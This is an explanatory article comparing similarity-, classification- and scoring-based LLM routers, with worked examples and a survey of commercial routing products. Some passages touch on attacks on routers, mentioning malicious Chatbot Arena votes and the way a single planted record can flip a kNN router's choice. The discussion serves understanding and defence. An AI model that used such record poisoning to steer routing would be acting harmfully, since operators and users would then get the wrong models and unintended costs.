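# Similarity-based, classification-based and scoring-based LLM routers: how each chooses a model and where each can fail

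## What an LLM router decides, and three ways of deciding

An LLM router is a program that reads a query and chooses which of several large language models (LLMs) will answer it, before any of them starts to answer. Companies that build services on LLMs use routers mainly to save money. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) lists the price of a million output tokens (words or parts of words) as $1.25 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and $75 for its Claude 3 Opus, sixty times as much. A router can save money by sending easy queries to the cheaper model and keeping the expensive one for hard queries, which the cheaper model gets wrong more often.

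The number of easy queries depends on the traffic. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to Mixtral-8x7B, a cheaper, self-hosted model. On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that spans 57 subjects, GPT-4o scored 73 and Mixtral 60. On 100 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the scores were 58 and 14. Mixtral already answered about 60 of the MMLU questions correctly, so paying for GPT-4o on those would have gained nothing. On the maths problems, using Mixtral to save money would have meant many more wrong answers.

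Most research on routers considers a choice between two models, a strong model that is more expensive and gives better answers on average, and a weak model that is cheaper and gives worse ones. Ong and colleagues chose this setting because it is common in practice, especially where a company wants to move some of its traffic from a proprietary model to an open one, and because a method for two models is a step toward the harder problem of choosing among many. The weak model may do just as well on a given query, and a router is useful to the extent that it can identify such queries in advance.

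The three designs compared here all choose a model from the query alone. A cascade has a cheap model answer first, then checks the answer and calls a more expensive model if it looks unreliable, so one query can mean paying and waiting for several models. A router calls only one model per query, but it has to predict answer quality before any answer exists. According to LMSYS's *RouteLLM*, a blog post by the same team as the paper, this is hard because the router must infer both the characteristics of the query and the abilities of the models.

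### Records

To make that guess, a router uses records, each made up of a past query and evidence of how well one or more models answered it. In preference data, the most common kind, the evidence is a verdict on whether the strong or the weak model answered the query better, or whether they tied. Ong and colleagues kept only the queries and verdicts and discarded the answers, so their routers learn which queries tend to go with which verdict, but not what a good answer looks like.

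Ong and colleagues took their verdicts mainly from human votes, and also from a judging model and benchmarks with known answers. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. They started with about 80,000 of these contests, set some aside for validation and dropped very short prompts, which left 65,000 comparisons among 64 models.

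Sixty-four models make 2,016 possible pairs, so the average pair accounts for under 0.1% of the votes, far too few to train on. The researchers therefore grouped the models into ten tiers by their scores on the Arena leaderboard, labelled the top two tiers "strong" and the third "weak", and pooled the votes. A router trained this way predicts whether a strong model will beat a weak one, and an operator who applies it to two particular models assumes that they behave like their tiers. Votes are also subjective, which makes malicious ones hard to spot, as Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*.

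Collecting judgements from a model is quicker than collecting them from a crowd. Ong and colleagues took queries that GPT-4 had already answered in a public dataset, Nectar, had Mixtral-8x7B answer them too, and asked GPT-4 which answer was better. This gave them about 120,000 records for roughly $700. GPT-4 may have favoured its own answers, though the researchers report that they followed recommended practice for removing bias from such judgements. They also fault an earlier router, Zooter, for learning from the grades of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), because such grades can carry over the rater's biases. That complaint seems to apply at least partly to a GPT-4 judge too.

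Benchmarks with an answer key can be used to compare models without relying on anyone's taste. If one model's answer matches the key and the other's does not, the first model wins. Ong and colleagues used this method to make comparison records from about 1,500 MMLU questions. It does not work for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a wedding speech or a business plan.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

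A router works on numbers, so it first needs the query converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A separate model produces the embedding, which usually has hundreds of entries or more.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths (the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries):

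cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Suppose each list has only two entries, and "How do I reverse a list in Python?" has the embedding (3, 4), "Flip the order of a Python array" has (4, 3), and "Write a limerick about autumn" has (−4, 3). All three have length 5. The two Python questions have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, while the first question and the limerick have a similarity of (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. A past vote on the second Python question is therefore good evidence about the first, while a vote on the limerick provides almost none.

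### From a win rate to a choice

From the query and the records the router computes a predicted win rate, its estimate of the probability that the strong model will answer this query better than the weak one. In symbols this is P(strong wins | q), where q is the query. The operator then sets a threshold, α, between 0 and 1, and the rule is short:

if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α, send q to the strong model; otherwise send it to the weak one.

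Raising α saves money but lowers quality. Suppose the router gives ten queries the win rates below, and the budget allows three calls to the strong model.

| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted win rate | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Model chosen at α = 0.55 | weak | strong | weak | strong | weak | weak | strong | weak | weak | weak |

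The third-highest win rate is 0.58 and the fourth-highest is 0.49, so any α above 0.49 and up to and including 0.58 sends the desired three queries to the strong model. The table uses 0.55. If α were exactly 0.58, query 4 would go to the strong model under the rule used here, but to the weak model under Lin and colleagues' version, which has > instead of ≥. The difference is negligible on real traffic, where exact ties between a win rate and the threshold are presumably rare.

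If a strong call costs 60 units and a weak call costs 1, as with Opus and Haiku for answers of equal length, sending all ten queries to the strong model costs 600 units. The routed mixture costs 3 × 60 + 7 × 1 = 187 units, about 31% of that. The ten win rates add up to 4.14, so if they are accurate, the strong model would give the better answer on about four of the ten queries. The three queries that the router sends to it account for 2.06 of those expected wins, while three queries picked at random would on average account for 1.24. The router still sends the weak model about two queries on which the strong model would have won.

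The strong model can be the better choice even when its win rate is below one half, because part of the remaining probability belongs to ties. Query 9, at 0.49, might have a 0.40 chance of a tie and only a 0.11 chance of a win for the weak model. The threshold α is better understood as the lowest chance of improvement at which the operator is willing to pay for the strong model. With a budget for five strong calls, an α of 0.40 would send queries 5 and 9 to the strong model as well.

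When a router has to meet a budget, only the order of its win rates matters. If every win rate and the threshold α were halved, the router would make the same choices, so win rates from different routers are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues tested the four routers that Ong and colleagues had published and set each one's threshold at the median of its own win rates, so that half the queries went to the strong model. On the MMLU questions, the median was 0.587 for the BERT router, 0.245 for the matrix-factorisation (MF) router, 0.224 for the similarity-weighted (SW) router and 0.203 for the causal-LLM router. An operator who set α to 0.3 for all four would send most of these questions to the strong model with the BERT router and fewer than half with any of the others. Operators therefore have to set the threshold using each router's win rates on a sample of their own traffic, and even then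 the share of new queries sent to the strong model may differ from the share in the sample.

### Three families of router

All four of these routers end by comparing a number with α, but each computes a different number. Zhang and colleagues divide routers on roughly this basis into similarity-based, classification-based and scoring-based designs.

A similarity-based router compares models by their average results on past queries, giving more weight to queries similar to the new one. A classification-based router learns from past records to estimate the probability of each possible outcome of the choice between models, such as "strong model wins". A scoring-based router predicts how well an individual model will answer the query and bases its decision on that prediction.

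Given a request to find the bug in forty lines of code, a similarity-based router might calculate that the strong model won 62% of past contests against the weak one, with contests about debugging weighted most heavily. A classification-based router might output probabilities of 0.55 that the strong model wins, 0.30 that the two tie and 0.15 that the weak model wins, without looking up any past query. A scoring-based router might predict a quality of 8.1 out of 10 for the strong model and 5.9 for the weak one, then convert the difference into a win rate.

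Ong and colleagues' SW router needs no advance training because it does its fitting afresh for each query. A new record can therefore affect the next decision, but the router has to keep its records available. A classifier doesn't need its records after training, but it has learned to choose only between particular models and hasn't been trained on the outcomes that a third would bring. A scoring router gives each model its own score, so it extends more easily to a longer list, provided there are records from which to learn the new model's score.

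Papers don't always agree on which family a router belongs to. Zhang and colleagues put MF under classification and the causal-LLM router, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, under scoring. Ong and colleagues describe the two the other way round. They say MF learns a hidden scoring function for the quality of a model's answer to a query, and they call the fine-tuned Llama a "causal LLM classifier". LMSYS uses the same language in its blog post.

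Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Zhang and colleagues, too, call MF a "bilinear scoring function" in their experiments, which fits poorly with the category they put it in. The disagreement about the causal-LLM router is more serious because the two papers describe different computations. Ong and colleagues say it outputs probabilities for the comparison labels (strong wins, tie, weak wins), which would make it a classifier by anyone's definition. Zhang and colleagues say it predicts a grade from 1 to 5 for the weak model's answer and converts the probability of a low grade into the strong model's win rate. That grade is a score for a given model, although the strong model never receives one.

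Lin and colleagues group routers by how much they have learned. Training-free routers, of which SW is the main example, have no learned parameters. Parametric routers, such as MF, learn a compact description of queries and models. The third group uses deep neural networks and includes the causal-LLM router and one based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. This grouping suits their subject, which is how attackers exploit the learned parts of a router. It is less useful for understanding what a router's output means, since it puts a classifier and a grader of answers together only because both are large networks.

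| Router | Zhang and colleagues | Ong and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | By the number it computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW | similarity-based | similarity-weighted ranking | training-free | similarity-based |
| BERT | classification-based | classifier | deep network, by their definition | classification-based |
| MF | classification-based | scoring function | parametric | scoring-based |
| Causal LLM | scoring-based | classifier | deep network | scoring-based |

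As the last column shows, SW is similarity-based, BERT is classification-based, and MF and the causal-LLM router are scoring-based. Calling the causal-LLM router scoring-based depends on Zhang and colleagues' description of the one they tested. A version that worked as Ong and colleagues describe would be classification-based, like BERT.

### Where routers are in use

The router most people have used is the one in ChatGPT, though OpenAI has since withdrawn most of it. In July 2025 paying users had seven models to choose from, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tests router that automatically selects ChatGPT model*, and many found the choice difficult. GPT-5, released that August, automated the choice. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picked between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and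 any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, and already planned to merge the two models into one. Zhang and colleagues repeat an estimate that the router saved OpenAI about $1.86 billion a year.

Free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan lost automatic model selection within months. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) traces the change to ChatGPT's release notes of December 11, 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, says it affected hundreds of millions of people. For a while in 2026, automatic selection remained as an option in a settings menu, on by default, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model* describes. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in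 ChatGPT* that a single model now gave Plus and Pro subscribers both instant answers and more deeply reasoned ones, with a slider for the amount of reasoning.

By late November 2026, ChatGPT no longer did much automatic choosing between models. Plus and Pro users set the level of thinking themselves, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. In most workspaces of large organisations and universities, the Instant setting no longer moves to a higher level automatically. *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* lists two exceptions: workspaces configured for medical routing, and older models that may still route requests for safety or personal finance. On the Business plan, ChatGPT can still add reasoning to an Instant answer, but *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists GPT-6 Sol as the model for every level from Instant to Extra High, so the software is deciding how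 long the model thinks rather than which model to use.

Several companies now sell routers to businesses that buy models from more than one supplier. In 2024 LMSYS compared its routers with those of Martian and Unify AI, and Zhang and colleagues name a third company, NotDiamond. Larger firms have followed. In August 2026 Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, announced a router that picks from a list of models approved by the customer, according to Business Today's *Snowflake claims 3x token efficiency from AI model routing*. In October the network company Cloudflare released a public trial version of its Auto Router. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, reported in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model, at a third of the cost.

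NVIDIA's NeMo Switchyard, an open-source routing library from 2026, uses more than the query to choose a model. In *AI agents are changing how companies choose which AI model*, Shivam describes a coding agent (a program that works through a task in many model calls) that uses a strong model to study the code and a smaller one to make the changes, then returns to the strong model if the tests fail. Because it waits for test results, this kind of routing is more like a cascade than the designs above. NVIDIA claims it is about as accurate as the best models at roughly a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 throughout, but Shivam notes that nobody independent has audited the figure.

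Most of these products can't be assigned to one of the three families because their published descriptions omit the number that the router computes. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-5 router lists its inputs and training signals but not its architecture. LMSYS measured Martian and Unify AI from the outside, and Business Today reports, without giving the method, that Snowflake's router weighs quality and cost. Cloudflare has disclosed that a classifier rates each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. These ratings describe the request, not how any model would answer it, so the family depends on how the router uses them to choose a model, which Cloudflare hasn't stated. Switchyard's code is open, but developers tune its routing logic to their own priorities, so the family may differ between installations.

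## Similarity-based routers: averaging over past queries

The simplest similarity-based router finds the past queries closest to the new one, averages each model's results on them and picks the model with the best average after allowing for price. This is the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) method, where k is the number of past queries used. It works best with a separate score for every model on every stored query. Benchmarks with answer keys provide such scores, as do grades from a judging model, but preference votes don't, because they only record which answer won. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that collects these scores by sending each query to 18 models and storing the score and token cost of every answer.

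### The k-nearest-neighbour rule

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, writes the rule as a utility u for each model m on a query q:

u(q, m) = s(q, m) − λ · c(q, m)

Here s is the model's average score on the k nearest records, c is its average cost on them, and λ is a number the operator sets to convert cost into score. The router works in five steps:

1. It computes the embedding of the new query.
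2. It compares this embedding with those of the stored queries, usually by cosine similarity, and keeps the k closest.
3. For each model, it averages the scores on those k queries.
4. It subtracts the price penalty, λ · c.
5. It sends the query to the model with the highest result.

Suppose k is 5 and the five nearest records give the results below, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

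| Neighbour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Weak model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Suppose the price penalty is 0.3 for the strong model and 0.005 for the weak one, which costs a sixtieth as much. The strong model's utility is then 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the weak model's is 0.8 − 0.005 = 0.795, so the router sends the query to the weak model. If the weak model had got neighbour 5 wrong, its average would drop to 0.6 and its utility to 0.595, and the query would go to the strong model.

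The difference between the two penalties, 0.295, acts like the threshold α in a router built on win rates, because the strong model gets the query when its average lead is at least that large. With five neighbours, the strong model must be right on at least two more of them than the weak model, and with 100 neighbours, on at least 30 more. A single altered record, including one planted deliberately, can change the choice only when the lead is already just above or below that threshold, which happens far more often with five neighbours than with 100.

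Some kNN routers use a majority vote instead of averages. Each neighbour counts as one vote for the model that had the higher utility on it. In the altered example, the weak model wins the three neighbours that both models got right, because it is cheaper, and the strong model wins the other two. The weak model therefore wins the vote 3 to 2, although averaging picks the strong one. The results differ because a vote ignores the size of each win, and each of the strong model's two wins was more than twice as large as each of the weak model's three.

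### Choosing k and the embedding model

A small k makes the averages noisy. If the weak model is right on 80% of queries of some kind, its average over five of them has a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.04 over 100. With five neighbours, chance alone can produce an error more than half the size of the price penalty in the example. A large k reduces the noise but brings in queries that are less similar to the new one.

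Li compared k = 10 with k = 100 on ten collections of text queries, measuring the area under the quality-cost curve traced by varying λ, scaled to a maximum of 100. The average area rose from 49.23 with ten neighbours to 52.68 with 100, and most of the gain came from a few collections. With a pool of Qwen2.5 models, ten neighbours scored 39.67, below the 41.98 for random choice, while 100 neighbours scored 56.18. On instruction-following queries k made almost no difference, and on a set of Python programming problems ten neighbours did slightly better. One collection had only 563 stored queries, so 100 neighbours made up more than a sixth of it. The best k therefore depends on the number of records and how closely they are packed, and an operator has to find it by testing on queries held back from the store.

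The embedding model mattered less in these tests. Most of them used BERT embeddings with 768 entries. Switching to a newer model, SFR, whose embeddings have 4,096 entries, raised the score of kNN with 100 neighbours from 77.22 to 77.71 on RouterBench, a standard set of router tests. The gain was larger on the programming problems, from 58.67 to 62.22. The longer embeddings take more than five times the memory. At 768 entries, each record needs about 3 kilobytes, so a million records need about 3 gigabytes. An operator who changes the embedding model also has to embed every stored query again, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable.

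### Li's argument for simple routers

Li argues that researchers have been building routers more complicated than the problem requires. The argument depends on locality, which means that if two queries lie within a distance δ of each other, any given model's utility on them differs by less than some small amount ε, which shrinks as δ does. Where this holds, a model's results on neighbouring queries give a good estimate of its result on the new query, and a neural network can add little to that estimate.

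To check for locality, Li took pairs of queries, measured how closely the models' scores on one matched their scores on the other, and grouped the pairs by distance. Agreement fell as distance increased, with a correlation of −0.815 on science questions and −0.875 on grade-school maths. These correlations probably make the method look better than it is. The description suggests they were calculated from the groups, which would average away most of the variation between individual pairs, and a router has to deal with individual queries.

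There is also a theorem that the number of records kNN needs is proportional to 1/δᵈ, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. A network with L layers needs at least on the order of L/ε² records. The comparison favours kNN when d is small, and Li estimated d at between 2 and 28 for RouterBench. Halving δ takes 4 times as many records when d is 2 and about 268 million times as many when d is 28, so the theorem gives little support for kNN at the upper end of that range.

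The experiments are more persuasive. The table gives the average area for text queries and for text-and-image queries, the loss when the router was trained on one RouterBench dataset and tested on others, and the time it took to route all of RouterBench.

| Router | Text | Text and images | Loss on unfamiliar queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, k = 100 | 52.68 | 72.12 | 2.63 | 66 |
| Linear regression | 53.14 | 71.68 | 3.33 | 85 |
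| Matrix factorisation, linear | 52.73 | 70.26 | 6.67 | 96 |
| Small neural network | 51.71 | 68.11 | 4.22 | 116 |
| Graph neural network, k = 100 | 51.82 | 71.75 | 3.82 | 872 |
| Attention network, k = 100 | 50.18 | 71.46 | 4.52 | 883 |
| Random choice | 40.35 | 56.25 | – | – |
| Oracle | 64.91 | 85.69 | – | – |

On text, kNN scored about halfway between random choice and the oracle, an imaginary router that always picks the best model. It beat the graph and attention networks and ran about 13 times as fast, even though they ran on GPUs and it ran on CPUs. It performed about the same as linear regression, which predicts each model's score as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Over five repeated runs, linear regression averaged 77.52 and kNN 77.31, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.27. These results are good evidence that simple routers are enough, but weaker evidence that the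 simple router should be kNN. When kNN took a vote among the neighbours instead of averaging them, it came last on text, scoring 39.75 with ten neighbours and 38.98 with 100, while every other router scored above 42.

### Averaging over clusters

A cluster router divides the space of queries into fixed regions beforehand and stores one average per model for each region, so it doesn't have to search its records for every new query as a kNN router does. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the K-means algorithm to sort a large set of past queries into K clusters by their embeddings, which doesn't require any scores. It then measures each model's error rate in each cluster on a smaller set of queries with known answers. The router assigns a new query to the nearest cluster and picks the model whose error rate there plus a price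 penalty is lowest. With only one cluster, every query would go to the same model.

A cluster router can use unscored queries to form its clusters, which helps when scores are scarce. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested routers on models absent from training, for which the only scores came from a tenth of the data. The cluster router gave the best quality for its cost in most cases. They attribute kNN's poor results largely to its being limited to that tenth, while the cluster router also used the unscored queries.

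They also built routers from Chatbot Arena queries and tested them on a different collection, EmbedLLM. The area under kNN's quality–cost curve was 0.472, below the 0.507 of a baseline that ignores the query, while the cluster router reached 0.529. This seems to conflict with Li's finding that kNN lost the least on unfamiliar queries. The two studies used different queries, models and numbers of scored records, so kNN's robustness probably depends on the records it has.

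Clusters and neighbours can also be combined. In the Million LLMs Track of TREC, an annual evaluation of information-retrieval systems, entrants ranked 1,131 models for each query without calling any of them. One entry, described in *How to Choose the Right LLM?* (Riano and Fang, 2025), used a judging model to grade past answers 0, 1 or 2. It averaged each model's grades over the 100 past queries nearest the new one, weighted by similarity, and separately over the new query's cluster, one of 40. The final score weighted the neighbour average at 0.45, the cluster average at 0.5 and the model's overall average at 0.05. A model with averages of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0, in that order, would score 0.72 + 0.6 + 0.05 = 1.37. The overall average steadies the estimate when the neighbours are atypical.

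Of Riano and Fang's five entries, this one was the best at placing a good model near the top on 342 development queries, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.736 (a score of 1 would mean that a good model always came first). Another entry ordered the top ten better, though it used no grades and relied only on how closely models' past answers resembled the new query. Riano and Fang tuned their settings on the same 342 queries and did not yet have the official results, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

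### Weighting every record: the SW router

The SW router of Ong and colleagues has no k. It uses all its records for every query and gives the similar ones more weight. Because those records are verdicts on contests between models, it needs a way to turn wins and losses into a probability, and for this it uses a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Each competitor has a strength, ξ, and the probability that the strong model beats the weak one depends only on the difference between their strengths:

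P(strong wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_weak − ξ_strong))

Equal strengths give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Ong and colleagues print the exponent with the opposite sign, so a lower ξ is better. The probabilities are the same as long as the fitting uses the same expression.

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded results most probable, with each record counted according to its weight. With two classes of model, strong and weak, the fitted probability that the strong class wins is the total weight of the contests it won divided by the total weight of all the contests. The SW router is therefore also an averaging router, but it weights every record instead of using a cut-off as kNN does. The published formula has no cut-off, although Zhang and colleagues describe the router as retrieving the most similar training queries, which suggests one.

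The weight of a record is

ω = 10^(1 + S)

where S is the cosine similarity between the new query and the record's query, divided by the highest cosine similarity between the record's query and any query in the dataset. (If the dataset includes the record itself, that maximum is 1 and the division has no effect.) Ong and colleagues chose the base of 10 because it worked best in practice. Take four past contests with S of 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, of which the strong model won the first and third. Their weights are 100, 63, 20 and 10, so the predicted win rate is 120 / 193 = 0.62. Without weights it would be 0.5.

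The ratio between two records' weights is 10 raised to the difference between their values of S. If S runs from −1 to 1, the nearest record can count at most 100 times as much as the farthest. That would require a record whose embedding points in exactly the opposite direction to the query's, which is unlikely for ordinary text. If the farthest record has an S of 0, the ratio is at most 10, and it is smaller when the query has no close match, as is often the case. Ong and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity to the nearest Arena record was 0.48 for MMLU questions and 0.61 for questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. If S equals cosine similarity, the nearest record would count about 3 times as much as an unrelated one for the average MMLU question and about 4 times as much for the average MT-Bench question.

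That is a small advantage among 65,000 records. If each of the 100 nearest records had ten times the weight of each of the others, together they would hold 1.5% of the total weight. A kNN router with k = 100 would give those 100 records all of the weight.

The fitting is also slow, because the router has to repeat it for each query. In Ong and colleagues' measurements, SW handled 2.9 requests a second on CPUs, while MF handled 155 on a GPU. Routing a million requests cost about $39 with SW and $3 with MF, but SW still added no more than 0.4% to the cost of generating the answers with GPT-4.

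### A narrow band of win rates

With weights this flat, the predicted win rate should stay near the dataset average for any query. The medians that Zhang and colleagues report for three benchmarks are consistent with this.

| Router | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW | 0.224 | 0.229 | 0.221 | 0.008 |
| BERT | 0.587 | 0.552 | 0.506 | 0.081 |
| MF | 0.245 | 0.262 | 0.160 | 0.103 |
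| Causal LLM | 0.203 | 0.336 | 0.113 | 0.224 |

The range of SW's medians is a tenth as wide as the next narrowest router's. The weights could explain this, by a rough calculation. Suppose the strong class won 22% of all 65,000 contests but 50% of the 650 most similar to the new query, a very large local difference. If those 650 count three times as much as the rest, the predicted win rate is 0.225, and if they count ten times as much, it is 0.243. A kNN router that used only the 650 would predict 0.50.

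The benchmarks aren't similar enough to explain why the win rates differ so little. GPT-4o led Mixtral by 13 points on MMLU and by 44 on GSM8K, yet SW's median win rate rose by only 0.005 between the two, while the causal-LLM router's rose by 0.133. A shortage of similar Arena records may well contribute, since even steep weighting can't make up for missing data. The flat weights imply that win rates also vary little within each benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues' medians can't confirm this because they don't measure spread.

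The level of these win rates is also odd. A Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for ties, so if the strong model has a 0.22 chance of winning, the weak one has a 0.78 chance. That is hard to believe when the classes were defined by leaderboard rank. The 0.22 would make more sense as the weak model's chance, although Zhang and colleagues present it as the strong model's. Anyone who deploys the router should run some clearly easy and clearly hard queries through it to check which model's chance the number gives.

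The scores are so close together that the threshold α must be set very precisely. On each of the three benchmarks, more than half the queries go to the strong model at α = 0.22, but fewer than half do at α = 0.23. A change of 0.01 would hardly matter to most routers, but here it can determine what an operator pays for most of the traffic, so even rounding α to two decimal places is risky. The threshold also goes out of date as new records arrive. If the strong class had won 22% of 65,000 contests, another 1,000 contests that it won would raise its overall share to 23.2%, a bigger shift than the gap between any two of SW's medians. The operator would have to reset α after every sizeable update.

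The router can still be useful, because the order of the win rates determines which queries go to the strong model. When Ong and colleagues added about 1,500 MMLU records to the Arena data, SW had to send 35% of queries to GPT-4 to recover half of GPT-4's lead over Mixtral on MMLU, down from 56% without them. Small differences in win rate within the band can evidently be informative.

### Where the records mislead

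That result also points to the first weakness of the design, its dependence on records near the query. A kNN router always finds k neighbours, however far away they are, and averages them in the same way. It might choose a model for a question about maritime law based on five questions about parking fines. Li suggests two warning signs that an operator can monitor. One is an unusually large distance to the k-th neighbour, which means the region has few records. The other is that different models did better on different neighbours. In either case the router can fall back on a default, such as the strong model. However, the warnings catch only queries that look unfamiliar, and a query can have plenty of close neighbours that are poor guides to which model suits it.

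Averaging over past queries can mislead a router when queries share a topic but differ in difficulty. "Solve 2x + 3 = 7" and a competition problem about equations may have similar embeddings. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of easy and hard algebra questions. The strong model gets 95% of both kinds right, while the weak model gets 95% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones, which averages to 55%. With a price penalty of 0.3 for the strong model and almost nothing for the weak one, the strong model scores 0.65 and the weak one about 0.55, so the router sends the whole cluster to the strong model. It then pays for the strong model on every easy question, although the weak model would have done just as well. If 80% of the questions were easy, the weak model's average would be 79%, and the router would send it every question, including the hard ones it usually fails.

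Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a general version of this point. The extra errors an ideal cluster router makes, compared with the best possible router, are at most the average over queries of the largest gap between a model's error rate on a cluster and its error rate on the query itself. That gap is large when a cluster mixes easy and hard queries. They also tried describing queries by difficulty instead of meaning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the training queries with seven yes-or-no attributes of difficulty, and a small model learned to predict these from the ordinary embedding. Clusters built on the seven numbers did best in the test on unfamiliar queries, with an area of 0.545 against 0.529 for clusters built on the full embedding. This supports the idea that ordinary embeddings leave out some of what a router needs, but it isn't conclusive, because seven numbers are also less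 prone to overfitting than 768, and Jitkrittum and colleagues credit the more compact representation.

Stored scores also go out of date when a provider updates a model. In the second version of the five-neighbour example, the query went to the strong model because the weak one had failed on two neighbours. If an update fixed both failures, the router would still send such queries to the strong model, at unnecessary expense. An update that made the weak model worse would be more harmful, because the router would keep using its old scores and users would get bad answers. To detect such changes, an operator needs to store the model version with each record and rerun a sample of queries after an update. Rerunning is easy where there is an answer key, but human votes have to be collected again.

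### New models and traceable decisions

The same dependence on records makes a new model easy to add. An operator runs it on the stored queries, scores the answers and includes the scores in the averages. A cluster router needs only a modest set of scored queries to estimate the new model's error rate in each cluster. Neither router needs retraining, but producing the records costs money. Ong and colleagues paid roughly $700 for 120,000 judged comparisons, or about $6 per thousand. They already had the strong model's answers, however, and a more expensive model or judge would raise the price considerably.

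Li counts quick updates as an advantage of kNN routers. New records can be added to a kNN index in milliseconds, while the paper says trained routers typically take hours or days to train. The contrast is fair for large networks but much weaker for linear regression, which performed about as well as kNN in the same study and can be refit on a few thousand records in seconds.

The more distinctive advantage of a kNN router is that a person can trace its decisions to their source. If a customer complains about a bad answer, the operator can read the five or 100 neighbouring queries, see which model did well on each and judge whether they were a sensible comparison. The operator can then delete an irrelevant neighbour or correct a wrong score and rerun the choice. With SW, the list would run to 65,000 contests. Reading them one by one would explain very little, because no single contest can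 account for more than about 0.015% of the result, as long as none of them has a negative similarity to the query.

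## Classification-based routers: predicting the better model

Unlike a kNN or SW router, a classification-based router needs its records only during training. The standard example is the BERT router of Ong and colleagues. BERT is a small language model that Google released in 2018 for analysing text, and a router built on it is quick and cheap to run. In Ong and colleagues' tests, it handled about 70 requests a second on a single GPU, at roughly $3 per million requests.

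### From a query to three probabilities

BERT reads up to 512 tokens of the query and condenses them into a list of numbers. A final layer converts the list into a raw score, called a logit, for each of three labels: strong model wins, tie, and weak model wins. The softmax function then turns the three logits, z₁ to z₃, into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(label i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

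Raising e to the logits 0.69, 0.69 and 0 gives about 2, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 5, gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues use these probabilities as their example and take the predicted win rate to be 0.4.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible by reducing the cross-entropy loss. For one record, this loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label. For the output above, the loss is 0.92 if the strong model won or the two tied, and 1.61 if the weak model won. Suppose 100 records have almost identical queries, and the strong model won 40, tied 40 and lost 20. The output [0.4, 0.4, 0.2] gives an average loss of 1.05, while a more confident [0.8, 0.1, 0.1] gives 1.47. No output gives a lower average loss than the true shares. This is why the outputs can be read as probabilities,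 but only if the classifier had enough records and the new queries resemble them.

Training also changes BERT itself, so the classifier can learn to move the embeddings of an easy and a hard algebra question apart if their labels differ. A kNN router uses fixed embeddings, so the two questions may stay close together. Ong and colleagues trained their classifier for about 2,000 steps of 16 records each, which covers about half of the 65,000 Arena comparisons.

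The paper specifies BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. However, *bert_mmlu_augmented*, a trained version that RouteLLM offers for download, is an XLM-RoBERTa model, a multilingual relative of BERT with 278 million parameters. Anyone auditing this router should check which network is running.

### What to do with a tie

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes the same router differently from Zhang and colleagues. In its account, the router compares the probability that the weak model answers better with the probability that the strong model wins or the two tie. The output [0.4, 0.4, 0.2] then gives a win rate of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the query goes to the weak model under Zhang and colleagues' description and to the strong model under Shafran and colleagues'.

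The definitions in Ong and colleagues' paper support 0.4, because a tie is a separate label and the win rate is the probability of "strong wins" alone. Their formula for the BERT router yields a single number, as a two-label classifier would, but they don't explain how they handled ties in its training. Anyone who trains a two-label version has to decide how to label ties, and treating a tie as "the strong model did not win" fits the definition of the win rate.

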